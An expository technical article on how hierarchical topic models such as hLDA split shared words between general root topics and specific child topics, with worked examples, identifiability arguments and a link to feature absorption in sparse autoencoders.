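# How hierarchical topic models divide shared vocabulary between general and specific topics, and what this says about feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

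## Topics, trees of topics and the words they share

A topic model is a statistical model that describes a collection of documents using a limited number of topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over the words in a vocabulary. In a genetics topic, "gene" and "dna" have high probabilities and "jury" has a very low one. A hierarchical topic model arranges its topics in a tree, with general topics near the top and specific ones further down. Most texts mix general and specific vocabulary. An article on the genetics of yeast contains "the" and "of", which occur in any English text, words such as "result", which occur across the sciences, and words such as "chromosome", which few other fields use. The model has to assign each of these words to a topic, and many words would fit more than one.

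A similar difficulty has come up more recently with sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to study language models by breaking their internal activity into many separate units, some general and some specific. Hierarchical topic models go back at least to 1999, so there is a longer record of how such a division works in practice.

### Flat topic models

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced the standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in a paper of the same name. They describe it as an imaginary procedure for producing documents. For each document, the procedure draws a list of topic proportions, say 70 per cent genetics and 30 per cent statistics. For each word position, it then draws a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic. Word order does not matter. The proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over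 lists of shares that add up to one. Its parameters control how evenly the shares are typically divided.

The probability of a word w in a document d is therefore a sum over the topics k:

p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) · β(k, w)

Here θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in document d, and β(k, w) is the probability of word w under that topic. LDA draws a topic for each word, so one document can mix several topics, whereas a simpler clustering model would draw one topic for the whole document.

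Although authors don't write this way, the procedure is useful because an algorithm can run it in reverse. The algorithm starts from the documents and looks for the topics, the proportions and the word-by-word topic assignments that would make those documents likely. An exact answer would require a sum over every possible way of assigning the words of the corpus to topics, which is infeasible, so researchers approximate. One common method is Gibbs sampling, in which the algorithm goes through the corpus many times and redraws the topic of each word given the current topics of all the others. In *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, Blei reports a run on 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* with 100 topics. For an article about how many genes an organism needs to survive, the result used only a handful of topics. The model doesn't name its topics, but a reader would label these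 genetics, evolution, disease and computers. Blei, Ng and Jordan make "no epistemological claims" for their topics beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

An invented corpus has four documents of ten words each and a vocabulary of six words, "the", "animal", "paw", "bark", "fin" and "gill". Two documents are about dogs, and each contains "the" four times and "animal", "paw" and "bark" twice each. The other two are about fish, and each contains "the" four times and "animal", "fin" and "gill" twice each. An LDA model with two topics can match these frequencies exactly if each document uses only one topic. The dog topic gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "animal", "paw" and "bark" 0.2 each. The fish topic gives "the" 0.4 and "animal", "fin" and "gill" 0.2 each. For a fifth document, half about dogs and half about fish, the formula gives "paw" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2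 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

Both topics contain "the" and "animal", which together account for 0.6 of each topic's probability. LDA allows a third topic to hold those two words instead, but nothing in the model would mark that topic as more general than the other two. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) point out in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* that flat models like LDA contain no information about how abstract a topic is or how topics relate to one another.

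### Trees of topics

In a tree of topics, every node is a topic. The root topic is at the top, and each parent topic has its child topics directly below it. A topic's ancestors are all the topics above it on the way to the root, and its descendants are all the topics that branch from it. A path is the chain of topics from the root to a leaf, which is a topic with no children. *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) motivates the tree with an example. A document that contains the topic "unsupervised learning" is likely to also contain the more general topics above it, "machine learning" and "computer science".

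Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA) builds this idea into LDA. In the first paper on it, *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, Blei, Griffiths and colleagues replace LDA's free mixture with a mixture along one path. For each document the procedure draws a path from the root to a leaf. It then draws the level weights θ, the shares of the document's words that come from each topic on the path. For every word position it draws a level according to those weights, and then a word from the topic at that level. The path formula is the LDA formula with levels in place of topics:

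p(w | d) = Σₗ θ(d, l) · β(c(d, l), w)

where c(d, l) is the topic that stands at level l on the document's path. Topics off the path contribute nothing, while the root contributes to every document in the corpus. If the tree has no branches and consists of a single chain, Chen and colleagues note, hLDA turns back into ordinary LDA, with the levels as its topics.

The model also makes prior assumptions about the tree and its topics, before the algorithm processes any text. The tree comes from the nested Chinese restaurant process, in which each new document tends to follow branches that many earlier documents have taken but occasionally opens a new one. The topics come from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter η, the topic-word prior. This parameter controls how many different words a topic is expected to hold, and small values favour topics that concentrate on a few.

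A root topic with two children is enough for the invented corpus. The root gives "the" a probability of 2/3 and "animal" 1/3. The dog topic gives "paw" and "bark" 1/2 each, and the fish topic gives "fin" and "gill" 1/2 each. With level weights of 0.6 for the root and 0.4 for the leaf, a document on the dog path has "the" at 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, "animal" at 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and "paw" and "bark" at 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 each, which are the frequencies in the dog documents. The tree's three topics share no words, whereas the flat model produced the same frequencies with two topics that overlapped heavily.

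The formula adds up contributions from several levels, but the procedure behind it draws each occurrence of a word from exactly one topic, which the fitting algorithm has to infer. Suppose the dog topic also gave "animal" a probability of 0.2. For an occurrence of "animal" in a dog document, the root would then contribute 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and the dog topic 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the odds are five to two for the root. A Gibbs sampler draws one of the two levels at those odds and assigns the whole occurrence to it. The next "animal" in the same document may go to the other level. In practice the level weights are unknown, and the sampler estimates them as it goes. For each level, the rule that Chen and colleagues give for one such sampler multiplies the number of the document's other words currently at that level (plus a constant from the prior) by the probability of the word under that level's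 topic.

The 2007 paper by Blei and colleagues prints one such set of assignments for the abstract of a computer-science paper on the maximum-flow problem. The hierarchy has three levels, and every word in the model's vocabulary is tagged with its level: 0 for the root, 1 for the middle topic and 2 for the leaf. "The", "of" and "is" are tagged 0, as are "method" and "analysis". "Algorithm", "time" and "bound" are tagged 1, and "graph", "vertex" and "network" are tagged 2. Most of these tags match what a reader would choose by hand, but some don't. "Paths" is tagged 1 and "path" 0, because the model treats the singular and the plural as unrelated vocabulary items. "Into" is tagged 1 and "out" 2. The tags come from a single state of the sampler, near the most probable one it found, and some could differ in another state.

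Blei and colleagues explicitly leave a topic's level of abstraction formally undefined and rely on patterns of usage in the corpus. In this model, a word is general if documents on most branches of the tree use it, whatever it means. Stop words, also called function words, are the extreme case: very common words with little subject content, such as "the". In a corpus of computer-science abstracts, "algorithm" is nearly general too, though it would not be in a newspaper.

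### Two meanings of "parent topic"

The word "parent" has two senses in this literature. Hierarchical clustering, the older technique, starts with every document as a leaf and merges similar documents, then similar groups, until one group contains everything. A parent's word distribution in such a tree is an average of its children's, so the children's frequent words reappear in the parent. Some topic hierarchies work in a related way, assuming from the start that a parent and its children have similar distributions.

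*The Cluster-Abstraction Model* (Hofmann, 1999) presents a model that groups documents into a hierarchy and at the same time sorts their keywords by level of abstraction, without labels or other supervision. The first hLDA paper describes its own model as a fully generative version of Hofmann's. His method fits one set of parameters to a given corpus by maximum likelihood, while hLDA adds prior distributions over the level weights, the topics and the tree itself. In both models, a parent topic holds the vocabulary that the documents below it share, so its children need not repeat it. Blei and his co-authors illustrate this with a root topic that puts all of its probability on function words, while the topics beneath it put none there.

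The invented corpus shows how much the two senses differ. The first three columns of numbers come from a clustering with one cluster for dogs, one for fish and a parent that averages them. The last three come from the path model above.

| Word | Dog cluster | Fish cluster | Clustering parent | Root topic | Dog topic | Fish topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
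| animal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| paw | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| bark | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| gill | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the clustering, an occurrence of "animal" in a dog document counts towards both the dog cluster and its parent, because the parent's numbers are calculated from its children's. In a path model, the same occurrence counts towards only one topic. If it is assigned to the root, it doesn't count towards the dog topic, whose probability goes to "paw" and "bark" instead. The documents determine the total probability of "animal", 0.2, but the formula allows that total to come from the root, the leaf or both. The question of which topic gets a shared word therefore arises only in the path model. Path models also make a single topic harder to interpret on its own. The dog topic in the table has no "animal"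 in it, so a reader who looked only at that column might conclude that the dog documents never use the word.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. When a language model processes a text, each token (a word or a piece of a word) produces a list of numbers at every layer of the model. One such list, x, is the SAE's input. Researchers assume that x is a sum of directions, each standing for some property of the text, and that there are more of these properties, or features, than numbers in the list. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This produces a much longer list, f(x). Its entries are called latents, and a latent "fires" when it is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies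 each direction by the value of its latent, then adds the products and a constant to get the reconstruction x̂. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an early application of SAEs to a small language model, extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

An SAE, like LDA, is trained without labels. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize a loss, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in its basic form in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* as ‖x − x̂‖² + α · Σ f(x). The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the summed strengths of all the latents. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input well and still leave the features tangled together. Raising the penalty makes fewer latents fire and worsens the reconstruction. A common variant drops the penalty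 and keeps only the K strongest latents on each input. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the basic design, with the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

The SAE's reconstruction and the path formula have the same form, a weighted sum of learned components. Girrbach and Akata (2025) go further in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* and derive the usual SAE loss from a modified version of LDA. Features can also form a hierarchy, but it is a logical relation between them, and the SAE itself contains no tree. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", because every token that is the word "short" starts with S. An SAE with a latent for each feature could activate both on "short".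 They call it feature absorption when the "short" latent instead includes the "starts with S" direction along with its own, and the general latent stays at zero.

A general unit and a specific unit can thus both account for the same word in a topic tree, or for the same part of an activation in an SAE. Do the data determine which unit accounts for it, or do the assumptions built into the model?

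## Hierarchical LDA on scientific abstracts: function words at the root

In the first hLDA paper, Blei and colleagues fitted a tree with a fixed depth of three levels to 1,717 NIPS abstracts from 1987 to 1999. NIPS is a conference for machine learning and neuroscience, and the abstracts contain 208,896 words from a vocabulary of 1,600 terms. The eight most probable words of the root topic are "the", "of", "a", "to", "and", "in", "is" and "for". Of the two topics below the root, one has "neurons", "visual" and "cortex" among its top words and the other has "algorithm", "learning" and "training", so the second level separates neuroscience from machine learning. Six leaves cover narrower subjects, such as analog chips, speech and character recognition, and reinforcement learning.

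The model worked without a list of function words. The paper counts this in the model's favour, since most practical applications of language models needed such a list, which the paper calls "a nuisance".

The separation is incomplete. "We" and "on" are among the top eight words of the machine-learning topic. One leaf, which looks like a topic for mathematical notation, combines the letters "b", "x", "e", "n" and "p" with "any", "if" and "training". Some subject words appear at two levels. "Cells" is a top word of both the neuroscience topic and a leaf about neurons and circuits, and "learning" is a top word of both the machine-learning topic and the leaf on reinforcement learning. Abstracts on reinforcement learning presumably use "learning" more often than machine-learning abstracts in general, and the leaf can account for the additional uses.

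In their later journal paper on the model (2010), Blei and colleagues ran it on abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM* (a computer-science journal), *Psychological Review* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They again limited the tree to three levels and kept only terms that occur in more than five documents.

| Collection | Years | Abstracts | Words | Vocabulary | Topics in the tree |
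|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 1987–1999 | 1,717 | 208,896 | 1,600 | 9 |
| Journal of the ACM | 1987–2004 | 536 | 68,000 | 1,539 | 25 |
| Psychological Review | 1967–2003 | 1,272 | 136,000 | 1,971 | 52 |
| PNAS | 1991–2001 | 12,913 | 2.3 million | 7,200 | 56 |

The root of the computer-science tree holds "the", "of", "or" and "and". The second level separates databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third divides networking into verification and queuing. The psychology tree also has function words at the top, with behavioural, social and cognitive psychology below them. The PNAS tree has groups for neuroscience, immunology, population genetics and enzymology.

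### Why general words collect at the root

The nested Chinese restaurant process determines which documents share which topics. Every document's path starts at the root, the only topic that all documents share. At each topic on the way down, a new document follows an existing branch with probability proportional to the number of earlier documents that took it, or opens a new branch with probability proportional to a constant, γ. Suppose nine documents have passed through a topic, six to one child and three to another, and γ is 1. The tenth document goes to the first child with probability 0.6, to the second with probability 0.3 and to a new child with probability 0.1.

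The prior on the level weights also gives the root a large share of each document. The model treats a document's words as a stick of length one and breaks off a piece for the root, then a piece of the remainder for the second level, and so on. The fraction broken off each time is drawn from a Beta distribution (a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) with parameters mπ and (1−m)π. The average fraction is m, and π controls how closely individual documents keep to that average. In a tree of unlimited depth, the expected shares are m, m(1−m), m(1−m)² and so on, so the root's share is the largest for any m. In a three-level tree, the last level takes everything that remains, so with m = 0.5 the expected shares are 0.5 for the root, 0.25 for the middle level and 0.25 for the leaf.

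The root topic thus has to account for about half the words of every abstract. A root full of database terms would give a very low probability to half the words of every abstract on networking. A root made up of words that all abstracts use at similar rates does much better. Blei and colleagues call this "statistical pressure" towards general topics at the top. *Gaussian Hierarchical Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020), a later paper on a variant of the model, explains that the upper topics capture more general terms because documents use those topics more often. Similarly, a second-level topic has to serve all the documents on its branch, so it does best with the vocabulary that those documents share.

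The Gibbs sampler turns this pressure into word assignments by alternating between two steps. It draws a path for each document, given the current levels of all the words, and it draws a level for each word, given the current paths. For a word w, the second step uses the rule

chance of level k ∝ s(k) · (n(k, w) + η) / (n(k) + V · η)

The first factor, s(k), is the estimated share of level k in the document. The second is the smoothed frequency of the word in the topic at that level of the document's path. Here n(k, w) is the number of other occurrences of w that the sampler currently assigns to that topic, n(k) is the total number of words there, and V is the vocabulary size. The parameter η adds η imaginary occurrences of every word to the topic, so no word has a probability of zero. Blei and colleagues print only the numerator of the second factor. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2021)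 print the whole fraction in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*. The denominator matters because the topics on a path differ greatly in size.

For a three-level tree, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the numbers of the document's other words at the root, the middle level and the leaf, and let d be their sum. The shares are

s(1) = (mπ + d₁) / (π + d)

s(2) = (1 − s(1)) · (mπ + d₂) / (π + d₂ + d₃)

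s(3) = 1 − s(1) − s(2)

The prior therefore counts as π additional words in the document, of which mπ are already at the root.

Blei and colleagues print a sampler state for Goldberg and Tarjan's abstract on the maximum-flow problem, with 79 words at the root, 25 at the middle level and 13 at the leaf. The word "path" occurs once, at the root, so the sampler would redraw its level given 78, 25 and 13 other words at the three levels. The calculation below uses those counts, the journal runs' settings (m = 0.5, π = 100, and an η of 2.0 for the root, 1.0 for the middle level and 0.5 for the leaf) and their vocabulary of 1,539 terms. The counts for the three topics are invented, but the topics' sizes are plausible for a collection of 68,000 words.

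| Level | Share of the level, s(k) | "path" in the topic | All words in the topic | Smoothed frequency of "path" | Chance of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.593 | 40 | 40,000 | 0.00097 | 39% |
| Middle | 0.221 | 15 | 5,000 | 0.00245 | 36% |
| Leaf | 0.186 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.00198 | 25% |

In the root topic, for instance, the frequency of "path" is (40 + 2) / (40,000 + 1,539 × 2) = 0.00097. The word is about two and a half times as frequent in the middle topic, but the root is still its most likely level because the root's share of the document is 2.7 times as large as the middle topic's. A word that is only moderately general can therefore end up at the root just because so much of the document is already there.

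The result also depends on where the word's other occurrences are. If the root topic holds 4,000 occurrences of "the" and the other two topics none, the sampler assigns the next "the" to the root with a probability above 99 per cent. If instead the middle topic held 400 occurrences and the root none, with the same level shares, the next "the" would go to the middle level, again with a probability above 99 per cent. A sampler that redraws one word at a time can therefore stay for a long time in a state that is worse overall. In the 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues report that such local maxima can be a problem, so they restarted the sampler 25 times from random states and kept the run with the highest average posterior likelihood. The function words are at the root in that run, but other runs may not reach such a state.

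Words at the root also have no influence on a document's path. To choose a path, the sampler compares how well the topics on each candidate path predict the document's words at their current levels. The root is on every candidate path, so its contribution cancels out. Once "the" and "of" are at the root, differences in their frequency between documents no longer affect how documents are grouped, and the lower levels can follow the subject matter.

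### The maximum-flow abstract word by word

By a rough count, 66 of the 117 tagged words in the Goldberg and Tarjan abstract are function words. Of these, 61 are at the root, and the other five, including "either" and "except", are at lower levels. The root also has 18 content words, including "method" three times, "known" twice, and "concept", "analysis", "local", "data" and "path". In the phrase "data structure", "data" is at the root and "structure" is at the middle level.

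Many of these choices make sense for the corpus, since "method", "concept" and "analysis" occur in computer-science abstracts on any subject, and "data" probably does too. "Path" is harder to defend. Its plural occurs three times in the same abstract, in "augmenting paths" and "shortest paths", always at the middle level. A reader would put the singular there as well, but the two forms have separate counts, and the example above shows that a word with counts like those of "path" could easily be assigned to either level.

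Every word that occurs more than once in the abstract stays at a single level. "Method" is always at the root, "paths" always at the middle level, and "network", "original" and "flow" always at the leaf. The sampler could have split a word's occurrences across levels, but the rule makes this less likely, because each occurrence assigned to a topic raises the chance that the next will be assigned there too. The effect is strongest in small topics. In the example, one more "path" in the leaf topic would raise the word's frequency there by 28 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent at the root.

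### What the settings contribute

Blei and colleagues write in the journal paper that unsupervised learning needs assumptions, but that these should not shape the discovered structure more than the data do. For that paper's runs, they made two choices that favour a general root.

For the prior on the level weights, the preprint and the journal version print the values 0.5 and 100 under different symbols. The definition of the Beta distribution requires m to lie between 0 and 1, so m is 0.5 and π is 100. The authors say that this strongly biases the proportions towards the higher levels. Under this prior, the root's share is between about 0.4 and 0.6 in 95 per cent of documents. The prior is equivalent to 100 additional words per document, which is nearly as many as the text contains, since the abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM* average about 127 words. For an abstract of that length,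 the root's estimated share, s(1), would be 22 per cent if the sampler assigned none of the words to the root and 78 per cent if it assigned all of them there.

In the maximum-flow abstract, the root holds 79 of 117 words, or 68 per cent. The prior mean is 50 per cent, so the text raised the share well above it. But the prior mean was already close to the proportion of function words in the abstract, which is 56 per cent by the rough count above. If the prior assigns about half of every document to one topic, that topic almost inevitably fills with function words. Where the root's share is larger still, general content words such as "method" make up the rest.

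If m in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the chances for "path" become 28 per cent for the root, 27 per cent for the middle level and 45 per cent for the leaf. The most likely level moves from the root to the leaf. For "the", with its 4,000 occurrences at the root, the chance of the root remains above 99 per cent. The setting therefore seems to matter most for words of intermediate generality. These figures understate the effect of m, because in a full run the counts would also shift as the sampler went on.

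The other choice is η, which is set to 2.0 for the root, 1.0 for the middle level and 0.5 for the leaves, with the stated aim of encouraging many terms at the top and progressively fewer further down. In the example, an η of 0.5 adds 770 imaginary words to a leaf topic that holds 1,000 real ones. An η of 2.0 would add 3,078, which would flatten the topic and lower the frequency of "path" there by more than a third. Words the leaf doesn't yet contain would also be more likely to be assigned to it. The lower value keeps leaves specialized, so some of the contrast between a broad root and narrow leaves comes from the settings. Both papers define the model with a single η for all topics, while Chen and colleagues define it with a separate value for each level.

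The 2003 paper doesn't give the level prior or η for the NIPS run. For an artificial corpus in the same paper, Blei and colleagues describe a level prior "skewed toward higher levels". The NIPS run therefore likely had some upward bias too, but its size is unknown.

The root can collect function words only if the level weights give it a large enough share of each document's words. Chen and colleagues note that when the root's share in a two-level tree is close to zero, hLDA becomes a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model in which each document draws all its words from one topic. Each cluster would then need its own copy of "the", as the dog and fish clusters did in the invented corpus.

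The priors do not specify which words go at which level. The topic prior is symmetric, so it treats "the" and "vertex" identically. "The" is at the root of the NIPS and *Journal of the ACM* trees because the abstracts use it everywhere, and "vertex" is in a leaf because few of them use it. The subject groups at the second level also come from the data. They differ from one journal to the next although the settings were nearly the same for all three, except that γ was lower for PNAS to keep the tree to a reasonable size. The order of words from general to specific thus comes from the data, and the settings strongly influence where in that order the cut between two levels falls.

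Two sets of simulations tested whether hLDA can recover a known tree. The reported errors concern the shape of the tree and the documents' paths, not how often a shared word ended up at the wrong level. In the 2003 paper, which used 50 simulated collections from each of five trees, the sampler recovered the exact tree in 30 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the tree. In the journal paper, it recovered eight of ten simulated trees exactly. Of the other two, one had a single document on the wrong path, and in the other the model gave the inferred tree a higher probability than the true one. These ten collections had an η of 0.005, which produces topics with very few words and hardly any overlap. The authors expect trees to be harder to identify when topics resemble each other or words have several meanings.

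On real text, the settings can change the whole tree. In another experiment on the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, Blei and colleagues removed the limit on depth and let the sampler estimate m, π, γ and η. The most probable trees had around 140 topics, compared with 25 in the tree with fixed settings. The paper gives predictive scores for these larger trees but not their root topics, so it is unclear whether function words also collected at the root when the level weights were not fixed by hand.

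Koltcov and colleagues varied η directly, ten runs at a time, on several collections. One contains 11,967 abstracts from the Web of Science, a database of scientific papers. The abstracts are already sorted into 7 fields and 33 narrower areas.

| η | Topics at the second level | Topics at the third level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 482–652 | 1,751–2,242 |
| 0.01 | 68–93 | 325–453 |
| 0.2 | 2–5 | 6–13 |
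| 1 | 2 | 2–3 |

The ranges come from repeated runs with identical settings. None of the values of η gave numbers near 7 and 33, and the authors conclude that hLDA is too unstable for practical use. Their test counts topics without examining the words in them, so it doesn't contradict the finding that function words go to the root. The instability does affect the levels below the root. With 500 second-level topics, each covers about 24 abstracts on average and can hold the vocabulary of a narrow specialty. With two, each covers thousands of abstracts from several fields, so its most useful words would be those the fields share. The same word could then count as general in one tree and specific in another built from the same abstracts.

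### Flat LDA and stop-word lists

To show what the hierarchy adds, Blei and colleagues also fitted a flat LDA model with 50 topics to text from the *Journal of the ACM* and listed the five most probable words of ten randomly chosen topics. All ten lists contain "the". Seven begin with a function word, and five contain only function words. Two lists are identical, each consisting of "the", "of", "a", "is" and "in". Function words fill 39 of the 50 places in the ten lists, and words such as "algorithm", "objects" and "linear" fill the other 11.

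The dog and fish topics of the invented corpus both contained "the" because a flat topic that accounts for a large part of a document has to include the document's function words. The authors conclude that hLDA's topics are easier to interpret. The usual remedy for flat models is to delete function words with a stop-word list before fitting. The authors consider this reasonable for English text but not a general solution, because no such list exists for other kinds of data, such as images of scenes.

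The argument against stop-word lists is sound, and an automatic method can also find common words that a standard list would miss, such as "method" in computer science. But the root topic is an imperfect substitute for a list. Discarding the root's words as stop words would remove 18 of the 51 content words in the maximum-flow abstract, including "path". A flat model can also gather common words in one place if its prior favours some topics over others.

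Blei and colleagues also fitted hLDA and LDA to part of the *Journal of the ACM* collection and compared how much probability each model gave to the held-out abstracts. hLDA did better at every number of topics they tried in a range around 140, although each document could use only the topics on one path. They expect LDA to do better than hLDA when the number of topics is much larger. The result is good evidence that the tree captures real regularities in how abstracts share vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about which level a particular word belongs to, because the prediction depends only on each word's total probability along the path.

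## A two-branch tree worked by hand: many splits fit the same text

Trees that divide the vocabulary differently can still give every word the same total probability, and so fit a corpus equally well. A tree with one root and two children is small enough to work out by hand which trees do this. Unless a source is named, the algebra and figures below are calculated directly from the path formula and are not published results.

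### Moving root words into the children

Call the root topic β₀ and its children β₁ and β₂. A document on branch j that draws a share θ of its words from the root has the word probabilities

p = θ β₀ + (1 − θ) βⱼ

Now mix a fraction ε of the root topic into the child, and lower the document's root share to compensate:

βⱼ′ = (1 − ε) βⱼ + ε β₀

θ′ = 1 − (1 − θ) / (1 − ε)

The child's share of the document rises to (1 − θ) / (1 − ε). Multiplied by the new child topic, this gives (1 − θ) βⱼ, as before, plus some of the root topic. The root topic now enters the document by two routes, through the child and directly, and the two amounts add up to the old share:

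(1 − θ) ε / (1 − ε) + 1 − (1 − θ) / (1 − ε) = θ

Every word therefore keeps its probability. The only condition is that θ′ can't be negative, so θ must be at least ε. All documents on a branch use the same child topic, so ε can't exceed the smallest root share among them. Each branch can have its own ε.

Suppose the root gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "model" 0.2, the child topic consists entirely of "neuron", and a document draws half its words from each topic. The document's word probabilities are 0.4 for "the", 0.1 for "model" and 0.5 for "neuron". All four rows of the table produce these numbers.

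| ε | Child: neuron | Child: the | Child: model | Root share θ′ | "the" from the root | "the" from the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1/6 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With ε = 0.25, for instance, "the" has a probability of 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4, "model" has 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.1, and "neuron" has 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5. In the last row the root is empty and the child is a copy of the document's word frequencies, like the dog and fish clusters in the first invented corpus. A path model can thus gradually turn into a clustering without any change in fit. The assignments of individual words do change, since a sampler would assign a third of the occurrences of "the" to the child in the second row and none in the first.

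The same exchange occurs in a simpler problem, mixture proportion estimation. The task is to find the weight κ of a known distribution H in a mixture F = (1 − κ)G + κH when G is unknown. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) repeats a 2010 paper's observation that any smaller weight, κ − δ, fits equally well if G absorbs some of H. With κ = 0.5 and δ = 1/6, its formula gives the second row of the table. This problem has only one mixture, so δ can be anything from 0 to κ. In a topic tree, many documents share one child, so their root shares have to change together.

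### Moving shared words up into the root

The opposite move takes words that all the children have in common and puts them in the root. It has stricter conditions. Suppose that every child contains the same fraction ε of some common distribution c, so that βⱼ = (1 − ε) γⱼ + ε c, where γⱼ is the part specific to the branch. To strip c out of the children, a document's root share has to rise to θ′ = θ + (1 − θ) ε, and the new root has to be

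β₀′ = (θ β₀ + (1 − θ) ε c) / θ′

This expression contains θ, which differs between documents, but all documents share one root. The move is exact in two cases. If c is the root's own distribution, the expression reduces to β₀, and the move reverses the exchange above. If every document has the same root share, θ is constant and one root works for all of them.

In a numerical example of this failure, each child gives "we" a probability of 0.2 and its own word, "neuron" or "kernel", a probability of 0.8. The root is unchanged. Two documents on the neuroscience branch have root shares of 0.5 and 0.75.

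| | the | model | we | neuron | Root needed if "we" moves up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | the 0.667, model 0.167, we 0.167 |
| θ = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | the 0.75, model 0.188, we 0.063 |

No single root fits both documents. A root that fitted the first would give "we" a probability of 0.133 in the second, where the true value is 0.05. In a 120-word abstract, that is 16 occurrences instead of 6. Although "we" is common on both branches, it becomes more frequent when "neuron" does and less frequent when "the" does. This variation between documents is the evidence that "we" belongs in the children, and it would be absent if every document had a root share of 0.5.

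The evidence in real abstracts may be weak. Suppose a word belongs to a child topic and occurs about once in a 120-word abstract. If root shares range only from 0.4 to 0.6, the word's expected count falls from 1.2 to 0.8 across that range, a difference that is hard to distinguish from random variation without many abstracts.

This kind of variation could explain why the NIPS tree had "we" among the top words of its machine-learning topic. If machine-learning abstracts use "we" more often, relative to "the", than neuroscience abstracts do, no exchange can move the excess into the root. The part of "we" that follows the root's proportions can be placed in either the root or the machine-learning topic.

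### What would fix the split

Each document can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its word probabilities. All the documents on one branch lie on the straight line through the root topic and that branch's child topic, at positions set by their root shares. Two branches give two lines, and the root lies on both. If the documents on each branch vary and the lines differ, the root must be the point where they cross. The second branch therefore determines the root, which a flat model with two topics can't do. "Neuron" can't move into the root, because the documents on the other branch never use it.

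The child's position on each line is still undetermined. It can lie anywhere from the document with the smallest root share out to the point where some word's probability reaches zero. In the example, where the smallest root share is 0.5, the child could be anything from the last row of the table to the first.

Documents that use no root words would determine the split. If a neuroscience document has a root share of zero, ε must be zero, and the child topic is that document's own word distribution. A root word known to be absent from the children would also determine the split. Any exchange would put some of that word into a child, so ε must again be zero. The root share is then the word's frequency in the document divided by its probability in the root, which is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for "the".

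This second condition has a counterpart in the work on mixtures. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual assumption, irreducibility, which says that G contains no admixture of H. Under it, κ equals the smallest ratio of a word's probability in F to its probability in H, and both "the" and "model" give 0.5. If the second row of the table is the truth, so that the child does contain "the" and "model", the method would still return 0.5, although the true share is 1/3. Zhu and colleagues give practical cases where the assumption fails. In measurements of gamma radiation, for example, the background covers every energy at which the source of interest emits. A subject topic that itself includes every function word would be a similar case.

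They also prove that less information is enough, namely the probability that a single item came from H. If we knew that two thirds of the occurrences of "the" came from the root, the root share would be 2/3 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/3, and the rest of the split would follow. But a corpus has no such labels, and it is hard to say what an annotator would look for.

Work on flat topic models often assumes that every topic has an anchor word, which *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths* (2026) defines as a word with positive probability in that topic and zero probability in all others. An anchor word for the root is a word with positive probability in the root and zero probability in the children.

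The one general published result for trees is in Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*. They study whether a topic tree is identifiable, meaning that the data alone could determine it, and write that they know of no earlier work on the question. Their model is a simplified hLDA with a finite tree, in which each document draws its level weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. The topics on a path span a geometric shape, a line segment for two topics and a triangle for three, and each document is a point in the shape of its path. As documents get longer, their observed word frequencies approach these points. They prove that two trees that produce the same distribution of documents at every length must have the same shapes and path probabilities. This holds if every path has some documents and no two shapes of the same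 dimension lie in the same line, plane or higher-dimensional space. Recovering the individual topics also requires that no topic be a mixture of the others on its path.

The proof recovers the shapes in the mixture one at a time, starting with the one of lowest dimension. It considers only the documents in the line or plane containing that shape. Other shapes of the same or higher dimension contribute practically nothing there, so these documents determine the shape completely. The proof then removes that shape and repeats the step with the next.

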